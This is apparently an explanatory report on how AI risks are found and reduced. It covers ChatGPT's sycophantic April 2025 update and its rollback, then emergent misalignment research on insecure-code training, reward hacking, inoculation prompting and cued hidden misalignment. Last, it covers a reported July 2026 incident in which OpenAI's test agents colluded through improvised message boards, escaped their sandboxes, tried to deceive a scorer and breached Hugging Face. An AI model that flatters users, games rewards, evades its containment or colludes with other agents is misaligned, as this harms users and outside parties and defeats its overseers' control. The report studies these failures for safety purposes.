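The comparison on live users was the least suitable check for catching sycophancy, because flattery can raise every metric it used and could make a worse model look better. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on deliberate misuse. A sycophantic conversation can harm the user even when nobody is trying to misuse the model.

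OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores only because some expert testers on its staff felt uneasy about it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that managers approved it because users came back more often. The story comes from a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

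What the case shows depends on which account is right. If OpenAI's is, a test for sycophancy might well have stopped the release, because it would have replaced a vague feeling with a measurement. If the journalists are right, people inside the company had already identified the problem in this update, and managers might have overruled a test result too.

### A risk that researchers had already described

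*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early research on sycophancy. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found that five AI assistants matched users' opinions, deferred to users on factual questions and copied users' mistakes. Sharma's team also found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, as do the models that developers train to predict human preferences (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026).

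This implied that a reward signal based on users' ratings could encourage sycophancy, and that a comparison based on users' preferences could miss it. That was much more specific than a general warning that AI might manipulate people. Both papers were available before 2025.

OpenAI had also studied emotional reliance, in which people come to depend on a chatbot at the expense of other relationships. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the company's first such study to a new voice feature in May 2024. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people.

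Sycophancy was therefore a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged it, but the tests that a new version had to pass did not check for it.

Sycophancy was missing from OpenAI's release tests for several reasons. Research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. OpenAI had some tests of undesirable behaviour such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to block a release. Its Preparedness Framework covered severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also admits that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people had begun using ChatGPT for it much more over the previous year. Research had described sycophancy well, but was less useful for judging how badly it might affect someone in distress.

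### What a rollback can and cannot protect

A rollback replaces a new version of a system with an earlier one. Software companies use it for many kinds of faults, so it is a general protection, like the portable pumps that nuclear operators keep for any loss of cooling. OpenAI's staff could restore the old model without knowing why the new one had become sycophantic. The company published its first explanation only after the rollback had begun.

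Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Many blame training on human preferences, but Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This does not refute OpenAI's explanation, which concerns one update to a different model. But the continuing disagreement shows that people might have waited a long time for a settled theory.

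OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night was more targeted than the rollback. To make it, OpenAI had to know that the problem was flattery, though not what had caused it. To roll back the update, it only had to know that the new version was worse than the old one. Someone still had to notice this, and a defender of the claim that only identified risks can be reduced could fairly say that users had identified the problem by then. But the means to roll back were in place before anyone complained, and they would have worked equally well if the update had made ChatGPT rude.

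The speed was valuable. OpenAI had issued five major updates in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If it had left the flawed version in place until the next update, people would have used it for about 70 days instead of at most five or six.

Restoring the old model did not help people who had already acted on the updated model's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them had made a serious mistake because of the update, such as stopping a medicine, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody has published a count of how many did.

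A rollback removes only what the latest change added, so it also brings back the old version's faults. The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too. In March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

Rolling back an update suits harms that appear quickly, stop when the system changes and come from a system that its developer still controls. If a harm takes a year to show, the developer may have released several more versions by then and have no safe one to return to. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, restoring last month's agent will not bring them back. For such harms, limits on access and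 a slow initial release work better, because they are in place before the damage occurs. Someone still has to look for the right signs during a slow release, because users may like a harmful update, as the small group that first tried OpenAI's April update did.

Withdrawing a model can also become harder as people grow attached to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes how OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, after launching GPT-5, and restored it when users objected. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The version withdrawn in April 2025, by contrast, had been in use for only a few days.

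### What OpenAI added to its tests

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes. In its release notes for 22 January 2026, for example, it announced a more conversational default personality for a later model.

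In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans for parental controls and for sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which do more computation before answering. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance or mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests until late October.

OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Altman put weekly users at 800 million that month, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

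These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some of its users would have been in distress anyway. They are also uncertain, because when a condition is rare, false positives can make up much of what even an accurate detector flags. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,500, those errors would account for more than half of the 0.07 per cent. OpenAI published no matching figures for April, so nobody can use these to measure the effect of the flawed update.

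The new tests coincided with large gains. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51 to 98 per cent for emotional reliance and from 27 to 93 per cent for mental health. For threatening hate speech, an older concern, it rose only from 78 to 79 per cent. One would expect this pattern if listing a risk directs effort towards it, though OpenAI had also chosen the new tests to be hard for its models.

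Clinicians who reviewed the answers found a smaller improvement. They judged that the new GPT-5 gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance and 39 per cent fewer in those about mental health. They compared it with a different model from the one used for the automated scores, so the two results do not contradict each other. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

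### Whether models have become less sycophantic

Independent tests support part of OpenAI's claim. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on a combined measure of sycophancy, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. The results were considerably different in the developer interface, which most automated tests use, so a good score there may not reflect how the model behaves for the public.

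Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in one generation to 1.83 in the next, then fell to 1.48. Anthropic now publishes sycophancy scores too, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites its figures of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

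A harder test found a lot of sycophancy in recent models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages. The models failed between 26 and 64 per cent of the scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failing 27 per cent. The researchers had selected difficult scenarios, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Of the failures they identified, 94 per cent came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

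When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell to 3 per cent. But in separate scenarios about emotional support, failures such as ignoring or misdescribing the user's feelings rose from 1 to 16 per cent. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy to 8 per cent without this rise. A developer that tested only for sycophancy would have chosen the first prompt, despite its worse emotional support.

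Models can also become less sycophantic when a request is phrased one way without becoming less sycophantic in general. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices such as a cat's name. Many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, 105 of the 106 agreed more, by 24 percentage points on average. Parikh warns that if developers trained their models on requests like the first, a fixed test using such requests would make the problem look solved.

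How much harm the remaining sycophancy does is a separate question. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions about matters such as investments and sharing money, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot favoured arguments for whatever they were already inclined to do, yet on average it moved them away from that inclination, probably because its answers also included things they had overlooked. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. The result is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but the experiment did not cover the rare users in severe distress whom OpenAI began counting in October.

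## Emergent misalignment, a failure mode found by accident

In February 2025, two months before OpenAI's flattering update, researchers reported a failure that, unlike sycophancy, nobody seems to have described in advance. After they trained a language model to write insecure code, it recommended violence and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers and users want, and "emergent" means, as with emergent abilities, that larger models show the effect much more than smaller ones. Explanations and remedies followed over the next year.

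### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In January 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as one would expect.

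The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take, and suggested that someone who was tired of her husband could hire a killer. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 per cent, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

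To find the cause, Betley and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Training on the same tasks with secure code did not produce the effect. Training a model to obey harmful requests did not produce it either, so the effect was not just a loss of safety training. In the most informative control, they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. The assistant's replies were the same as before, yet the model did not become broadly misaligned. They inferred that the apparent intention behind the code matters, because giving people flawed code looks malicious when they haven't asked for it and aren't told about the flaws.

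The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected, so it is not a rate for everyday use. They also caution that such tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### An accidental discovery that experts had not expected

*On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Jan Betley's explanation of how the team came upon the effect. They had made the insecure-code models for an earlier project, which found that models can often describe behaviour they learned in training. When the team also asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves much lower scores than expected. The models' other self-descriptions had been accurate, so the researchers decided to check this one.

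Before publishing, they surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents rated how surprising each finding would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, from a team that later reproduced the effect in other models, takes the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

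The survey is useful because it guards against hindsight. After the paper came out, some people on social media said the result was obvious. One of them had predicted that altering some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but he was still surprised, and his prediction was too vague for a tester to know what to look for. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that the researchers know of nobody who predicted this type of behaviour. That makes emergent misalignment a much clearer example of an unanticipated risk than the stuck valve at Three Mile Island or the flattery in ChatGPT, both of which people had described beforehand.

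### OpenAI's explanation and a small dose of good examples

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, published on 18 June 2025, offered an explanation and a remedy. The full study is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). They first showed that the problem was not limited to code, since training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

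They then looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened or weakened these to see which ones changed the model's answers, and found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most influential was normally active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

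The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including some nasty ones. When developers train it on insecure code, imitating a nasty character is an easy way to produce the required answers, so the model also adopts that character's other habits.

Further training on good examples remedied the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned responses to practically zero. A similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later identified features that protect against the effect when strengthened, although weakening many of them did little to cause it.

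Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature could give an early warning of misalignment. They trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misaligned answers appeared only when about a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. But the feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, a level at which the usual test questions showed no misalignment.

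### Reward hacking and a change to the training prompt

No developer would deliberately train a product on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, so the practical importance of these experiments was uncertain. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related effect from reward hacking, which does occur in normal training. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by tampering with the tests a program must pass. Models that learned to do this during realistic reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways. OpenAI's researchers had seen a milder version in June, when models that learned to cheat on coding problems showed no misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

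*Conditional misalignment*, a later study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), reports the results of two remedies that Anthropic's researchers tried. One of them, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, removed the misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

The other remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompt saying the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and leaves it out when people use the model. The model still learns to cheat in training, but cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character, so less misbehaviour carries over to other situations. The teaching control in the original experiment worked for the same reason. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic said it had begun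 using the method to train its Claude models.

### Failures that the remedies left behind

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove misalignment or only make it harder to see. They asked the models the usual questions, then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
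|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code mixed with 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25% when told to write the answer as a piece of Python code |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% with the same instruction |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing a class |

With the cue, the answers were misaligned on many subjects besides code. The second row does not directly contradict OpenAI's success with 120 examples, because OpenAI's examples were secure code and the examples in this row were general conversations. The last row is harder to reconcile with the original study, in which the teaching control had seemed to prevent the problem. The control did mostly prevent it in GPT-4o, where the same cue produced only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers.

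Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that used the same answer format. When the training included an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play, seven of ten trained models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers restored that prompt during testing, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in many cases.

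These experiments differ from Anthropic's training, in which a model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. Both features seem to reduce misalignment. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers rather than another model's, misalignment under the restored prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. Adding written reasoning to a DeepSeek model's training data lowered its rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much hidden misalignment, if any, remains in Claude.

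Other researchers have since confirmed the main findings on reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces both the spread of misalignment and the benefit of inoculation prompting in an openly available training environment. As an alternative to inoculation prompting, the researchers also tried training a model, before the reward hacking began, on invented documents intended to change its beliefs. Tests suggested the model had absorbed the new belief, but misalignment still spread.

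Work on the remaining triggers is at an early stage. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts are more likely to bring the bad behaviour back if they produce internal activity similar to that produced by the inoculation prompt. That could help testers choose which prompts to try. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the trigger by training the model to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gives without it. A developer can do this because it wrote the inoculation prompt, but it wouldn't know what to train against if the trigger came from a few bad examples somewhere in its data.

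### Four months to an explanation, nine to use in production

OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in the year before the flattery episode. The last column of this table converts the time since the discovery into a number of updates at that pace.

| Date | Step | Months since publication of the effect | Updates at one per ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Researchers publish the effect | 0 | 0 |
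| June 2025 | OpenAI publishes an explanation and retraining | 4 | about 2 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports inoculation prompting and its use in production | 9 | about 4 |
| April 2026 | Researchers show that remedies leave hidden failures | 14 | about 6 |

Entirely new models come out less often than updates, but they also arrived faster than the remedies. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, between the discovery and the explanation, and GPT-5 in August, before Anthropic's report. Training on insecure code had more than twice the effect in GPT-4.1 that it had in GPT-4o. Developers and their customers were therefore training newer, more susceptible models before anyone had a tested remedy, although the released models were not necessarily misaligned in this way themselves.

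Four months is quick for science. Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons. The AI researchers had an easier task, though, because they could repeat the experiment in a few days and publish a fix without anyone's agreement.

The table also leaves out the time before February 2025, when anyone who fine-tuned a capable model on flawed data could have produced the effect without noticing. In the backlog model, the time to discovery determines how many failures are present at once, and nobody knows how long emergent misalignment went undiscovered.

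### Whether the harm could have been reduced sooner

Every measure aimed at emergent misalignment came after its discovery, which supports the claim that people must identify a risk before they can reduce it. OpenAI's researchers used questions already known to provoke misaligned answers, both to find the toxic persona feature and to show that retraining worked. They describe theirs as a fairly easy case because "the misaligned behavior had already been identified". In Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Spanish-language news report, Betley acknowledges that fully general remedies may not be possible with current models.

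But one general protection was probably working before anyone knew of the problem, because developers usually mix training data from many sources for unrelated reasons. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time after training on insecure code alone, but less than 0.4 per cent of the time when one training example in ten was a good conversation.

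However, mixing leaves the misalignment in place for people whose requests resemble the bad data, and makes it harder for everyone else to find. A developer who relied on mixing could be worse informed than one who had seen the model misbehave openly.

The better argument against the claim is that a tester could have detected the misalignment without suspecting that insecure code was dangerous, because none of the eight questions mentions code. If 20 per cent of answers are misaligned, ten answers have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one misaligned answer. Questions that nobody had selected for the purpose would elicit fewer. At a rate of 2 per cent, a tester would need about 150 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, but a machine could still do this in an afternoon.

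Other researchers had published suitable tests before 2025. The insecure-code models did markedly worse than the controls on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and on Machiavelli, which measures unethical choices in text-based games. A company that ran both tests on every fine-tuned model would have seen that something was wrong, although it might have blamed a general loss of quality.

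Once testers find such an effect, they can act without explaining it. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4o and got these answers could have discarded the new version the same day and kept the original, just as OpenAI restored an older ChatGPT before it understood what had caused the flattery. Only developers who want to keep training on data that may contain bad examples need the explanation and the later remedies. That includes most developers, since they cannot check all their data, but discarding the bad version would have given them some protection in the meantime.

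A broad test still requires someone to identify a type of harm, in this case conflict with human values, much as installing sprinklers requires someone to identify fire as a risk without knowing how one will start. Nobody had to predict that training a model on insecure code could lead it to advise hiring a killer, the link that surprised the experts.

Few people would think to test a coding model by asking it about marriage. Betley's team did so only because the models had described themselves as misaligned. But a company can ask every model general questions, whatever the model is for. OpenAI's researchers found another problem while doing this. For comparison, they were using an internal version of GPT-4o that had not had the usual safety training, and it sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. They had not known about this behaviour, and no theory of its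 cause led them to it.

### If the behaviour had been rare or hidden

A failure in one answer out of five is easy to notice, but after 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o failed in only 0.41 per cent of answers, even with the coding cue. In a typical test of 800 answers, that would be about three bad ones, which a researcher could attribute to errors by the judge. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad answer, a tester would need about 730 answers, all with the right cue. If only one test question in 100 included the cue, and the model never failed without it, the tester would need about 73,000.

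The cue can also be something evaluators would be unlikely to test. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model's score on TruthfulQA did not drop. If the original effect had depended on such a cue, the general questions and existing benchmarks would not have revealed it.

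Testers are more likely to find this kind of failure if they know what data the model was trained on. They could sort the data by subject and format, then repeat their general questions in the style of each group. They could do this without knowing which group is bad, but they would need complete records, and the number of tests grows quickly when different teams and outside suppliers all contribute data.

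Monitoring a model's internal features may also help, because the toxic persona feature became more active before the answers changed. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but had passed the main test. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the training data, without the questions that provoke misalignment, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features whose activity rose most. Someone would have had to read through the list and recognise it as a bad sign, which is much easier for people who already know what to look for. The researchers don't claim that the method would find a kind of misbehaviour nobody had seen.

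A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it appears to be in a test. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated often on graded tasks. In ordinary conversations it was no worse than the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible.

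Testers often make a test look like ordinary use, in case a model behaves well only when it is being watched. A realistic test would have missed the problem in this model, though an obvious one would have found it. Testers cannot know beforehand which kind of test will reveal a model's problems, so they need to run both, and to limit what the model can do in case both tests miss something.

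## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorization, and attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Most of those events had happened before, some of them inside OpenAI during the previous two months.

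### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

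Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

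The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden code for any task. They could have submitted these codes and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI was not using such a check.

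Some of the agents suspected that Hugging Face held information about it. On 11 July they got into the company's systems, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part. They obtained passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of source code. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but as far as anyone knows, it was not responding to the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

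Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It reported finding no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions, according to the technical account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity in its systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

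### Warnings from May to July

A month after the attack, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted how much OpenAI had conceded in its technical report. On 8 May an agent in training received a task that required files it could not reach, and tried to get past the network restrictions. On 12 May another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access.

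On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using an improvised message board and probing the internal network while taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

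At least two weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI had seen agents coordinate and probe its network during the same test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, or did not grasp its significance. Similarly, warnings about the stuck valve before the Three Mile Island accident failed to reach the people who needed them. By July, the risk of agents breaking out and working together was known but unlisted, at least within OpenAI. But nobody seems to have warned that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

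### Known parts in a new combination

Each main element of the attack had precedents. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had been trained to play a boat-racing game and went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. By 2026 researchers had documented many other forms of reward hacking, and Anthropic had shown that reward hacking could lead to wider misalignment.

Failures of test environments were also familiar. OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, published in September 2024, described a security test in which the target program had failed to start. The model found an unintended opening in the test's infrastructure and used it to get the answer. It did not escape onto the internet, and OpenAI considered the behaviour benign. But the model had responded to an impossible task by exploiting the systems around it, and ExploitGym produced the same reaction on a much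 larger scale almost two years later.

Researchers had also described coordination between agents. In 2024 Sumeet Motwani and colleagues studied whether language models could hide messages to one another in ordinary text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published by Lewis Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, listed collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents could fail. Two months later the MIT repository added a separate category for multi-agent risks. Much of this work concerned agents that people had set up to interact, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to be unaware of each other.

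OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool. Nobody searched the training records for unauthorized communication until after the attack, when OpenAI's researchers found that agents had occasionally invented their own channels when the tool was off, and that training had rewarded them for it. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

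It was therefore mostly the combination that was new, and it was much more dangerous than one would expect from the parts separately. Suppose that an attack takes five steps, and that a single agent has a 1 in 100 chance of managing each step. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing the attack. If 700 agents each work alone, the chance that any succeeds is about 1 in 14 million. If they share everything they discover, only one agent has to manage each step, and the chance of completing all five rises above 99 per cent.

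Real agents would gain less from sharing, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same step. Still, a developer that assessed its agents one at a time would have missed nearly all of this danger. To find it, the developer would have had to think of the combination, which is harder than listing the parts, as Perrow argued about interacting failures in nuclear plants. Even 20 known hazards can form 4,845 sets of four.

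Calling an event "rare" is also misleading in a test of this size. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent. After that, the other agents only have to find the board.

The agents' readiness to help each other was probably the least expected part of the attack. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. An agent running out of its allotted computation might volunteer for such an experiment, or others might press it to. In at least one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Such ethical concerns rarely limited the attack itself.

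### Was it an ordinary security lapse?

Some security specialists saw little that was new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the July announcements, calls the techniques "mundane" and the escape a classic containment failure. OpenAI had deliberately turned the safeguards off, so the test measured what its models could do at their limit rather than how they normally behave. The article advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborates it, because a company can benefit from a story about how powerful its models are. Elastic, which sells security software, also found that "the path was familiar" and that its existing detection rules covered this kind of behaviour.

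Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated much of the account of how the agents behaved. They took no payment from OpenAI, but it could redact their report. They had far too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They still corrected an important detail in early accounts, including the SANS article, which said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. In an automated review of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Many also looked for solutions, but about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

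The argument that the attack was novel is based on the agents' behaviour, not on their hacking techniques. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the intended flaw. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then carried on. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The sceptics are right that nobody had to predict any of this to prevent the attack. A sandbox with no path to the internet contains an agent whether it is trying to cheat or has made an innocent mistake. OpenAI had identified unauthorized network activity as a risk and built controls against it, but it based those controls on its understanding of the threat at the time, which did not include hundreds of cooperating agents searching for flaws around the clock. OpenAI could learn from past experience that it needed isolation, but that experience was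 a poorer guide to how strong the isolation had to be.

### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read the records of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding an affected run.

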